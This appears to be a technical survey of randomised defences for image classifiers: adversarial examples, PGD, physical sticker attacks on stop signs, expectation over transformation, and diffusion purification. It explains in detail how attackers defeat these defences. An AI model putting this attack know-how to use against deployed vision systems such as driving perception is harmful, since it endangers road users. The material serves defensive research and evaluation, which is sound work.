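# Randomised defences against evasion and physical-world attacks, and their limits on high-dimensional inputs

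## Evasion attacks, physical attacks and what a defence makes random

An image classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign a label to a picture from its pixel values. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker changes an input to the trained model so that the model gets it wrong, without interfering with the training. A *randomised defence* changes the input at random, picks the model at random, or takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The intuition is that a model is harder to attack when the attacker can't predict its exact behaviour. How far this holds depends on what the attacker knows about the random numbers, and on whether the defender has measured the protection or proved it.

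In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of an ImageNet photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but the output of the recognition network GoogLeNet changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

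Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. The model scores an input $x$ by the weighted sum $w^\top x$, and the attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. The score shifts most when each change follows the sign of its weight, $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and the input has $d$ values, this shifts the score by $\epsilon m d$. The shift therefore grows with $d$, the *dimension* of the input, even though the limit on each value stays the same. A 32×32 colour image has dimension 3,072. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel. If the weights have equal magnitude, random signs shift the score by about $\epsilon m\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 times less for such an image.

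Real networks are nonlinear, but they behave linearly enough for this attack, which needs little computation, to work on them. Training with random noise gives little protection against it. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Networks trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, while one trained on attacked images misclassified 17.9%.

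### Measuring a change and searching for a bad one

To compare attacks, one has to say how large a change is. For a change $v$ with entries $v_1,\dots,v_d$, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute entry, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length $\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_d^2}$. None of the $d$ squares exceeds the square of the largest entry, so

$$\|v\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|v\|_\infty,$$

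with equality when all entries have the same magnitude, as in a pattern of equal shifts up and down. A common allowance for small images is an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of 256 brightness levels. In a 32×32 colour image such a change can have an $\ell_2$ length of 1.7. In a 224×224 colour image, where $d$ is 150,528, it can reach 12.

The standard search for a harmful change within such an allowance is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first fix the set $S$ of allowed changes, for instance everything up to 0.031 in $\ell_\infty$. They use a *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly on the true label $y$. Then the attack runs as follows:

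1. Start at a random point within the allowed set around the image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether raising or lowering it makes the model do worse.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
4. If the result lies outside the allowed set, move it back to the nearest allowed point, and return to step 2.

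In one line, with $\Pi$ for the move back and $\theta$ for the model's parameters:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

This version is *untargeted*, since any wrong label counts as success. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label and instead lowers the loss for that label.

PGD needs the gradient, and so it needs access to the model. A *white-box attacker* has the model's weights and knows the defence, while a *black-box attacker* doesn't have the weights. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list the usual black-box methods: craft the attack on one's own model and hope that it transfers, query the target for its confidence scores, or query it for labels alone. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial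 Samples*, add an intermediate *grey-box* attacker, who may for example know the classifier fully but be unaware of the defence. A good score against an attacker unaware of the defence is weak evidence that the defence works, because the score may only reflect that lack of knowledge.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The panda attack assumes that the attacker can edit the digital image, which someone trying to fool a passing car usually cannot do. A *physical attack* is an evasion attack that changes the scene itself, and it has to work after a camera has recorded it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens, which use printed patches, stickers, projected light, clothing and 3D-printed objects. Many use an *adversarial patch*, a bounded region in which the attacker can set the pixels freely. Such a change is visible and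 local, unlike a faint shift across the whole image.

The best-known case comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, who put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their attacker cannot touch the vehicle's systems or the background behind the sign. The camera's distance and angle change continuously, the light varies, very faint patterns vanish in the sensor, and printers get colours wrong. To cope with all this they photographed signs under varied conditions, added artificial crops and changes of brightness, and searched for one sticker pattern $\delta$ that worked across the whole collection. Leaving out the terms for sticker size and printing error, they minimised

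$$\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $f$ is the classifier, $M$ is a mask that confines the pattern to graffiti-like shapes on the sign, and $T_i$ is the adjustment that makes the pattern turn and shrink with the sign. $J$ is the loss for the attacker's target label $y^*$, which was "Speed Limit 45".

In every image taken from fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away, the stickers made the classifier label the stop sign as a speed limit sign. They did the same in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video shot in a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour. Some of the margins were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave the speed limit sign 37% and the stop sign 31%.

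These numbers come from a classifier that Eykholt and colleagues built themselves, with three convolutional layers and 17 kinds of sign, and from pictures they cropped to the sign by hand. With a partly random crop, the success rate fell to about 70%, although the classifier still gave some wrong answer 90% of the time. A working car also needs a *detector* to find the sign in the frame before naming it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that these signs did not fool the detectors of the time, though Eykholt and colleagues found that an improved version of the attack did fool one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial products and found that published attacks succeeded 100% of the time against some functions of some systems, but far less often than expected overall. It gives a "spatial memorization" design, common in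 such products, as one likely reason for the lower overall rate.

Changes in light and viewpoint act as a kind of natural random defence, and the sticker attack beat it by optimising for the average over those conditions. Eykholt and colleagues warn defenders against relying on physical noise. Attackers use the same method, called *expectation over transformation* (EOT), against noise that a defender adds on purpose.

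### What the defender can randomise

A *draw*, $r$, is one sample of the random numbers used in a prediction, and $f(x;r)$ is the system's answer on input $x$ with that draw.

The simplest randomised defence makes one random change per prediction. One scheme that Sharad and colleagues review resizes each image to a random size or pads it with a random border of zeros. This is meant to make attacks tuned to exact pixel positions fail. The randomness also makes it harder for an attacker to search for an adversarial image, because a gradient computed with a single draw is a poor estimate of the average gradient over all draws.

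The defender can instead leave the input unchanged and randomise the model, either by picking a network at random from a trained pool for each input or by adding noise to the weights of a single network. An attack on one network in the pool may fail on another.

*Randomised smoothing* instead uses a vote. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all with an ordinary *base classifier* and returns the most frequent label. An attacker then has to change the majority label across a whole neighbourhood of the image, rather than find a single misclassified point. With infinitely many copies, the result would not depend on chance, because each label has a fixed probability under the noise and the most probable one wins. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) accordingly describes smoothing as using noise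 to build a deterministic classifier. Any protection the vote provides is therefore unlikely to come from unpredictability.

In practice, a vote and a single random change differ only in degree. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) treats the number of noisy copies as adjustable. With one copy, the system answers from a single random draw, but most of the randomness averages out with the 100 copies used in the published method.

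### What the attacker knows of the draw

The term "white-box" doesn't specify whether the attacker knows the random numbers a defence draws. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that the attacker has access to the network and the defence, "but not test-time randomness (only the distribution)". This report uses "white-box attacker" in that sense from here on. Such an attacker knows that the noise is Gaussian and how strong it is, but has to choose a change $\delta$ before the system draws the noise.

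Another attacker has also seen past draws. If the draws are truly independent, past ones don't help predict the next. But Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) point out in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that most random number generators are deterministic, so anyone who works out the internal state can compute all later numbers. For example, the default generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library, advances its state by the rule $X_{n+1} = (aX_n + c) \bmod m$ and then scrambles the output. Cryptographic generators are designed to prevent this kind of prediction, but with a weaker one, an attacker who can reconstruct past draws may be able to predict the next.

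Randomness does not help against an attacker who knows the next draw $r$. Once $r$ is known, $f(\cdot\,;r)$ is an ordinary fixed classifier, and the attacker can run PGD against it. Let $A(r)$ be the classifier's accuracy under this attack. Over many predictions, the defender gets the average of $A(r)$, which cannot exceed its largest value, so some single $r$, used every time, would do at least as well. In the 1990s, theorists proved a result of the same form for online algorithms, which must make decisions before seeing all their input. If the adversary knows even the random numbers, some deterministic algorithm matches whatever a randomised one can guarantee.

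The most that unpredictability can be worth follows from comparing the two situations:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \Pr_r\big[f(x+\delta;r)\neq y\big]\ \le\ \Pr_r\big[\text{some }\delta\text{ gives } f(x+\delta;r)\neq y\big].$$

On the left the attacker commits to one change for all draws, and on the right they pick a change for each draw. Suppose the defence draws one of two networks with equal chance, where only change $a$ fools the first and only change $b$ fools the second. An attacker who knows which network was drawn always succeeds, while one who does not know succeeds half the time. If the same change fools both networks, the two sides are equal and keeping the draw secret does not help the defence.

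Even that half can shrink if the attacker can try again. In the formal game of Sharad and colleagues, the attacker gets one candidate per starting image. Lucas and colleagues instead let the attacker submit the same input repeatedly, which requires no knowledge of the draw. A deterministic classifier would give the same answer every time. If a randomised classifier gives the right answer with probability $p$ on each fresh draw, then all $N$ answers are right with probability $p^N$, which is 36% for $p = 0.95$ and $N = 20$.

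### Robustness measured and robustness proved

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their best network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images, against their strongest attack. The figure is an upper estimate, because PGD can run out of steps without finding a harmful change that exists. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points on a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that similar searches would do no better, but it is little evidence about other kinds of search.

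Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven scored well because their gradients misled the attack. Using *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for a particular defence, they broke six of these completely and one partly. They observe that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that works.

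*Certified accuracy* meets that demand for a stated set of changes. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the answer. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of such methods, describes it as a lower bound on robust accuracy against any attack that meets the conditions. Robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under a particular attack. If an attack leaves 46 of 100 images correctly classified and proofs cover 30, then between 30 and 46 of the images withstand every allowed change. A later attack may lower the 46 but not the 30, because the proofs hold however the attacker searches.

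For randomised smoothing, the proof relies on sampling, so it holds with high probability (99.9%, say), and it assumes that the noise follows the stated distribution. Dahiya and colleagues tampered with a random number generator by changing one bit in every 64. The certificates then misstated robustness by up to a factor of 81, and the generator still passed the standard statistical tests. For physical attacks, the set of allowed changes matters more. A certificate against every $\ell_2$ change of length 1 covers the faint pattern on a small picture if its $\ell_2$ length is at most 1, but it does not cover stickers that turn parts of a red sign black and white. A guarantee against stickers has to hold for every way of filling the patch.

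## Random changes to the input or the network, and the attack that averages over them

Most randomised defences have no certificate, so the evidence for them is their measured robust accuracy. One simple defence from 2017 shows how inaccurate that measurement can be.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed a defence for ordinary ImageNet classifiers that take photographs of 299×299 pixels. For each prediction it works as follows:

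1. Draw a whole number $s$ between 299 and 330 and resize the image to $s\times s$.
2. Place the resized image at a random position inside a 331×331 square and fill the rest with zeros.
3. Pass the square to the network, which needs no retraining.

An image of side $s$ fits into the square at $(332-s)^2$ positions, so the number of possible patterns is

$$\sum_{s=299}^{330}(332-s)^2 = 12{,}528.$$

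On photographs that the networks already classified correctly, the random steps cost between 0.7 and 2.7 percentage points of accuracy.

Xie and colleagues then attacked the defended networks. One attack, an iterative method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest harmful change, reduced the undefended network Inception-v3 to 0% accuracy. With the random steps added, accuracy was 96.9% against an attacker who did not know of the defence and 97.4% against one who optimised for a single fixed pattern. It fell to 62.9% against one who optimised for 21 fixed patterns at once. Xie and colleagues stopped at 21 patterns because they considered an attack on all 12,528 computationally impossible.

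One of their side experiments suggests that an attack tuned to exact pixel positions fails when those positions move, even if the move is predictable. The defence enlarged every image from 330 to 331 pixels a side, with no random choice, while the attacker optimised for the original size. Inception-v3 still classified 97.8% of the attacked images correctly. An attacker who knew of the enlargement could have included it in the optimisation.

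The defence also came second in a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference, which ran 107 defences against 156 attacks and scored each defence by the share of attacked images it classified correctly. Xie and colleagues combined their random steps with *adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacked images. Their entry scored 0.924, while the same kind of network without the random steps scored 0.773 and came 56th. But every defence faced the same attacked images, so no attacker had tailored them to this one. The entry also averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns per image, so we can't tell from the score how much of the gain came from unpredictability and how much from averaging.

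### Random pruning, noisy weights and BaRT

A defence can also randomise the network itself. In *stochastic activation pruning*, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, each layer randomly sets some of its intermediate values to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. Other defences draw the network's weights from a probability distribution when the network runs.

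The most elaborate design of this period is the *Barrage of Random Transforms* (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues published in 2019. For each prediction, it randomly picks several of 25 image transformations, such as JPEG compression, swirls, blurs and colour changes, and applies them to the input in random order with random strengths. Raff and colleagues reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training.

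Although these defences are engineered very differently, an attacker can treat each one as a function $f(x;r)$ with a random $r$ and use the same method against all of them.

### Expectation over transformation

Researchers devised EOT to make attacks survive changes of view, as the stickers on the stop sign had to. Against a random defence, the draws of a random number generator take the place of the changing views. The attacker again looks for one change $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that does the most harm on average:

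$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(x+\delta;r),\,y)\big].$$

PGD needs the gradient of this average, which is equal to the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(x+\delta;r),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta;r),y)\big].$$

For random resizing and padding this is easy to see. The average is a weighted sum of 12,528 functions, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The attacker doesn't have to compute all of them. It is enough to make $k$ independent draws on one's own copy of the system and average their gradients:

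$$\hat g_k = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta;r_i),y).$$

The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step along the sign of $\hat g_k$, makes $k$ fresh draws, and repeats.

How good is the estimate? Write $g$ for the true average gradient and $V$ for the variance of a gradient from a single draw, that is, its expected squared distance from $g$. The errors of independent draws have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so the cross terms vanish when one squares their sum, and

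$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_k-g\|^2 = \frac{V}{k}.$$

The typical error is therefore $\sqrt{V}/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

The number of possible patterns does not appear in this formula, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. The argument from 12,528 patterns is flawed because the attacker's difficulty depends on how much the gradient differs from one draw to the next, and a defence can have an enormous number of patterns that all give similar gradients. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an error in the estimate does no damage unless it flips a sign.

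Expectation over transformation (EOT) searches for a single change to the input that works on average over the defence's random draws, so it fails if no single change fools the network on most of them.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT in 2018 to attack the defence of Xie and colleagues. Changes of at most 0.031 per pixel value cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 32.8% to 0.0%. They also made the network give a wrong label chosen in advance on every image. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws.

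The starting figure of 32.8% comes from a cruder attack that takes a single large gradient step, using the same 21 patterns as the iterative attack that left 62.9%. The single-step attack worked almost equally well on the patterns it had been tuned to and on new ones, but it was weak everywhere. Even on the undefended network, 33.0% of images survived it when Xie and colleagues ran it. Their iterative attack fooled the network on nearly every pattern it had been tuned to but often failed on new ones. EOT draws new patterns at every step, which keeps the strength of an iterative attack and stops it from fitting itself to a fixed list.

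Athalye and colleagues broke random pruning in the same way, by averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 9% for changes of 0.015 and to 0% for changes of 0.031. The defence's designers had tested it with one gradient step computed from one draw. Athalye and colleagues also broke a defence by Guo and colleagues that classifies 30 random crops of an image and takes a vote. Guo and colleagues had called the attacker's lack of access to the random numbers "particularly crucial" to a strong defence.

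### Too little randomness to need averaging

These results made EOT the standard tool against random defences. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether the averaging had been necessary in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). They repeated published attacks on five defences with only one random draw per step, adjusting the size and number of steps where that helped.

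| Defence | Gradients computed, with EOT | Success | Gradients computed, one draw per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detection by added noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

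Plain PGD was nearly always enough. An attack that Xie and colleagues had thought impossible took 200 gradient computations. PGD works here because it already averages over the randomness. Each small step uses a new random draw, and over 200 steps the errors largely cancel.

The table supports this most firmly for its first three rows. The fourth defence replaces part of the network with a discontinuous function and contains no randomness, as *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* explains in its appendix. Attackers averaged only to get a usable gradient from that function. The fifth defence is a test that flags an image if its label is unusually stable under noise.

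Averaging within each step begins to help the attack when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues tested targeted attacks on ImageNet against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They gave each attack 1,000 gradient computations. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps with ten draws each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

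### Training the network to tolerate the change

It would seem to follow that defenders should add more randomness. The trouble is that strong transformations also ruin the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, so defenders train the network on transformed images to win it back. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. Write $t_\theta$ for the random transformation and $F$ for the classifier. A classifier that tolerates the transformation perfectly satisfies

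$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)\quad\text{for every } \theta \text{ and every input } x.$$

If this holds, the random step has no effect on any answer. The attacker can ignore it and attack $F$.

They prove the trade-off in a small model. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The classifier goes by the sign, and the attacker may shift the input by 1. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and variance 1. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack:

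| Version | Correct without attack | Of these, still correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise added, decision threshold adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| The same, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% |

Noise raises the second column, and any change that restores the first column lowers the second again. The product of the two columns is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack, and it is 50% in every row. At these settings the defence protects nothing. It appears robust only because the classifier makes more mistakes even without an attack, which leaves fewer correct answers to lose. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion about such defences in general, attributing their observed robustness to errors that the noise introduces.

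Experiments on real networks partly support this. With up to six of BaRT's transformations on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on transformed images brought accuracy above 90%, and attack success rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise, some resistance remained after training. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.25$, training raised accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9% and the success of targeted attacks from 1.1% to 29.5%. The 1.1% means little, because a ten-class classifier with 14.7% accuracy is close to guessing and can hardly be steered to a chosen label. After training, the attack still failed on about 70% of the images, and on about 82% with $\sigma=0.5$, though accuracy then fell to 71.1%. These classifiers took a vote over 500 noisy copies, so the remaining resistance is unlikely to come from the unpredictability of the noise.

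Random rotation is a good test of the argument, and it exposes a gap. The equation above has to hold for every input, including attacked ones, while training on rotated photographs teaches the network only about photographs. Rotation acts on the picture and the attacker's pattern together. Apart from effects at the border,

$$t_\theta(x+\delta) = t_\theta(x) + t_\theta(\delta).$$

A network could recognise a penguin at any angle but react to the attacker's pattern at only one. The defence would then still help after training, because the pattern would fail at most angles.

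Gao and colleagues tested random rotation between −90 and 90 degrees on 1,000 ImageNet images, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. They gave the attacker 50 gradient computations per image. The attack succeeded on 100% of images, whether it used ten steps with five random draws each or 50 steps with one draw each. Targeted attacks reached 99.0% either way. Patterns that work across a wide range of angles therefore exist and are easy to find. Because the network had no special training on rotations, the result doesn't test the claim about training, but it does support the claim that such defences have too little randomness. Gao and colleagues recognise this gap, since they advise future designers to make the network's answers vary only on attacked inputs.

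### When EOT itself is too weak

Raff and colleagues had tested BaRT with EOT, and it had held up, partly because some of its transformations round values off, as JPEG compression does. A rounded function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero. Raff and colleagues therefore trained a small network to imitate each transformation and took the gradient through the imitation. Athalye and colleagues had introduced this kind of substitution as *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA).

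Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT, whose original code is not public, and tested it on Imagenette with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. Accuracy without attack was 88.1%. An attack that took gradients through networks imitating the transformations reduced it to 52.3%. Treating the transformations as if they did nothing was a stronger attack and reduced it to 36.5%, and using the true gradient wherever one existed reduced it to 25.2%. The imitations were poor partly because each output pixel of the imitating network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, and a random crop moves pixels much further than that.

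They then built the strongest defence of this type that they could. It used only transformations with proper gradients, and an automated search chose their strengths to maximise robust accuracy. The defence classified 89.0% of images correctly without attack and 70.8% under standard EOT, but only 6.3% under their own attack.

The difference came from three changes to the search, all of which deal with noisy gradients:

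- Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the network's raw class scores first, and then took as their loss the gap between the best wrong label and the true one.
- On the way back through the network, they gave more weight to the connections that skip layers. Gradients along these connections agree better between draws.
- They carried over part of the gradient from earlier steps (*momentum*), at several rates at once, which averages over time as well as over draws.

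Momentum alone left 23% of images correctly classified, and the first two changes without momentum left 51%. The strongest attacks also had the lowest gradient variance, as expected from the formula $V/k$. Even so, accuracy kept falling for more than a thousand steps of the search.

So an evaluation can include EOT and still be wrong by 64 percentage points. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that researchers often use as a benchmark, did even worse, leaving 85.5% of images correctly classified when combined with ten-draw EOT. Its attacks usually stop at the first wrong answer, which makes sense for a fixed classifier, but a random one may have given that answer only because of a single unlucky draw.

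The results were less dramatic on CIFAR-10, where the random defence kept 29.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, and 41.3% when Sitawarin and colleagues also trained it on attacked images. Two adversarially trained networks without randomness kept 45.3% and 46.9%.

### Transformation defences since 2025

The more recent *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tries to make EOT fail by making the gradients disagree. It puts four small trainable filters in front of a fixed network. Training keeps predictions on ordinary images correct and penalises the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients through different filters. This is close to what Gao and colleagues asked for, since the filters agree on clean images and are meant to disagree on the attacker's directions.

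Guesmi and Shafique tested their filters against PGD with EOT, using 40 steps and changes of up to 4/255. On ResNet-v2, accuracy was 84.7% without attack, 53.8% under this attack and 60.2% under one that adds BPDA. The 53.8% figure is the one to use, because the filters have exact gradients and an approximation can only weaken the attack. Without the penalties on gradient agreement, accuracy depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge. It was 75.7% against an attacker unaware of the filters and 3.7% against one who used EOT.

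Their main text gives no number of draws per step for this attack. With four filters, though, sampling shouldn't be the main obstacle, because the attacker can compute all four gradients and average them exactly. What matters is whether one change can fool the network through all four filters. Their theorem doesn't settle this, because it covers a change crafted on a single filter. Some geometry suggests that disagreement of this kind may not be enough. Suppose that the four gradients $g_1,\dots,g_4$ have equal length and stand at right angles to one another, which is where the penalty reaches zero. Their average $\bar g$ then satisfies

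$$\bar g\cdot g_i = \tfrac14\|g_i\|^2 > 0,\qquad \cos(\bar g, g_i)=\tfrac12 .$$

A small enough step along $\bar g$ raises the loss through every filter. Gradients at right angles to each other slow the attacker down, but only opposing gradients would stop the attack. DRIFT's 53.8% may still reflect some real protection. But the tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues also scored 70.8% against ordinary EOT before the attack was improved, and nobody should be confident in DRIFT's figure until someone has tried comparable improvements against it.

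*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shifts the image by a few pixels, computes the network's internal features, shifts the features back into place and averages them over many shifts. The implementation uses every shift of up to $d$ pixels in each direction, which makes $(2d+1)^2$ shifts, or 49 for $d=3$. It is therefore deterministic, despite the word "stochastic" in the title, and an attacker can take the exact gradient through all the shifts without EOT.

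Lao and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10, starting from an adversarially trained network that kept 46.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. With the averaging added, accuracy was 55.2% when the attacker ignored the shifts and 52.4% when the attacker went through all of them. The gain against the second attacker was therefore about six points, none of which can come from unpredictability. Their table has no matching adaptive result for AutoAttack, so the six points are also an upper estimate.

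### What the cost of an attack shows

Both papers emphasise the amount of computation required. Lao and colleagues report that the informed attack takes eight times as long, and that its memory use for a 224×224 image rises from 346 MB to 10.6 GB. They call this "an inherent defensive advantage", but the advantage is weak, since the graphics card Gao and colleagues used for their experiments in 2022 has 11 GB of memory. The attacker can also avoid most of the extra memory use by computing the averaged features first and then working back through one shift at a time, though this repeats some computation.

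Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this argument. If two defences are equally robust but one takes ten seconds to attack and the other takes one second, they write, "the robustness *has not increased*". That seems right for an attacker who can work offline. Someone who prints a sticker runs the computation once and can use the result on every car that passes. Later work on printed patches relies on EOT in this way. Computation time matters more if the attacker has to compute a new change for each input within a fraction of a second.

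Attacks that need a lot of computation or memory reliably hinder the people who evaluate defences. Guesmi and Shafique left out the full attack on diffusion purification, which removes an attack by adding noise and then denoising the image, because it needed more memory than they had. For similar reasons, Sitawarin and colleagues could not train their Imagenette defence against a thousand-step attack. Evaluators run such attacks with fewer steps and fewer random draws, so the robust accuracy they report is too high.

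### Attackers who can only send queries

Randomness has better support against a black-box attacker who relies on queries. Such an attacker has no gradient to average and has to estimate slopes by trial. A typical method picks a direction $u$, sends the image shifted slightly each way, and compares the losses computed from the returned scores:

$$\hat D = \frac{L(x+hu)-L(x-hu)}{2h}.$$

If each loss contains independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the error of $\hat D$ has standard deviation $s/(\sqrt2\,h)$. Because $h$ has to be small, the noise is greatly magnified. Suppose the shift changes the loss by 0.01 in each direction and $s$ is 0.1. The difference to be measured is then 0.02, while the noise in it has a standard deviation of about 0.14. One pair of queries would be enough without noise, but here the attacker has to average about 50 pairs just to reduce the error to the size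 of the difference.

The query attacker's samples yield the slope in only one direction, while a white-box attacker gets the slope for every pixel value from a single backward pass through the network. Both attackers' errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, but the query attacker starts with a much larger error and needs a separate query for each sample.

Noise of this kind can come from random changes to the input, or the defender can add it to the returned scores. Adding noise to the scores is attractive because it need not change the label if the noise is smaller than the gap between the two highest scores. It does nothing against an attacker who has the network, because they can read the scores before the noise is added.

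In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work, Gao and colleagues say that random transformations help against attackers with few queries, but report no evidence that they help in the white-box setting. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the original BaRT paper contains no test with a black-box attacker, even though earlier researchers had found that randomness was the most common reason gradient-free attacks failed.

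An attacker can also get around the noise by developing the attack on their own network and transferring it, which requires no queries. Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to work out from the system's answers which transformations it uses, then compute the average on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the transformations. Where one wrong answer is enough, the attacker can benefit from the noise by resubmitting the same image. The protection is therefore strongest for a service that limits or charges for queries, keeps its network secret, and bases its decisions on more than one answer.

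## Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

Strong noise ruins an ordinary classifier's accuracy, and a classifier trained to tolerate the noise loses much of the protection. *Diffusion purification* is meant to avoid this trade-off by repairing the noisy image before it is classified. It uses a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. Image generators of this kind create a new picture from pure noise, but a purifier starts from a noisy copy of the input and should produce much the same picture without the attack.

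Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It works as follows:

1. Choose a point $t^*$ on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise).
2. Shrink the pixel values of the input $x$ slightly and add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:
$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$
where $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows.
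3. Run the diffusion model from $t^*$ back to 0. At each of many small steps, remove a little of the noise that the network detects and add some fresh noise.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The classifier needs no retraining, and the defender doesn't have to guess the kind of attack in advance, as adversarial training requires.

The first stage draws random noise $\epsilon$ once, and the second draws new noise at every step. The second stage can also be run deterministically, which Nie and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the random version, although both classified about 90% of ordinary images correctly. They suspected that the deterministic version was weaker because it had less randomness. But the same gap would appear if the randomness had only made AutoAttack less effective,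 without making the classifier more robust.

### How much noise to add

The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack but not so strong that it destroys the image's content, because the diffusion model may then produce a clean picture of something else. Nie and colleagues used $t^*=0.1$ for the CIFAR-10 test above and 0.15 for ImageNet.

They also proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images shrinks as the noise grows. The theorem doesn't show how close the distributions get at a given $t^*$, and a rough calculation suggests that they remain far apart. Diffusion models commonly use a pixel scale from −1 to 1. With the noise schedule in Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), $t^*=0.1$ adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.34 relative to the image. An attack of 8/255 shifts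 each value by at most 0.063 on this scale, so the noise at any single pixel is about five times larger.

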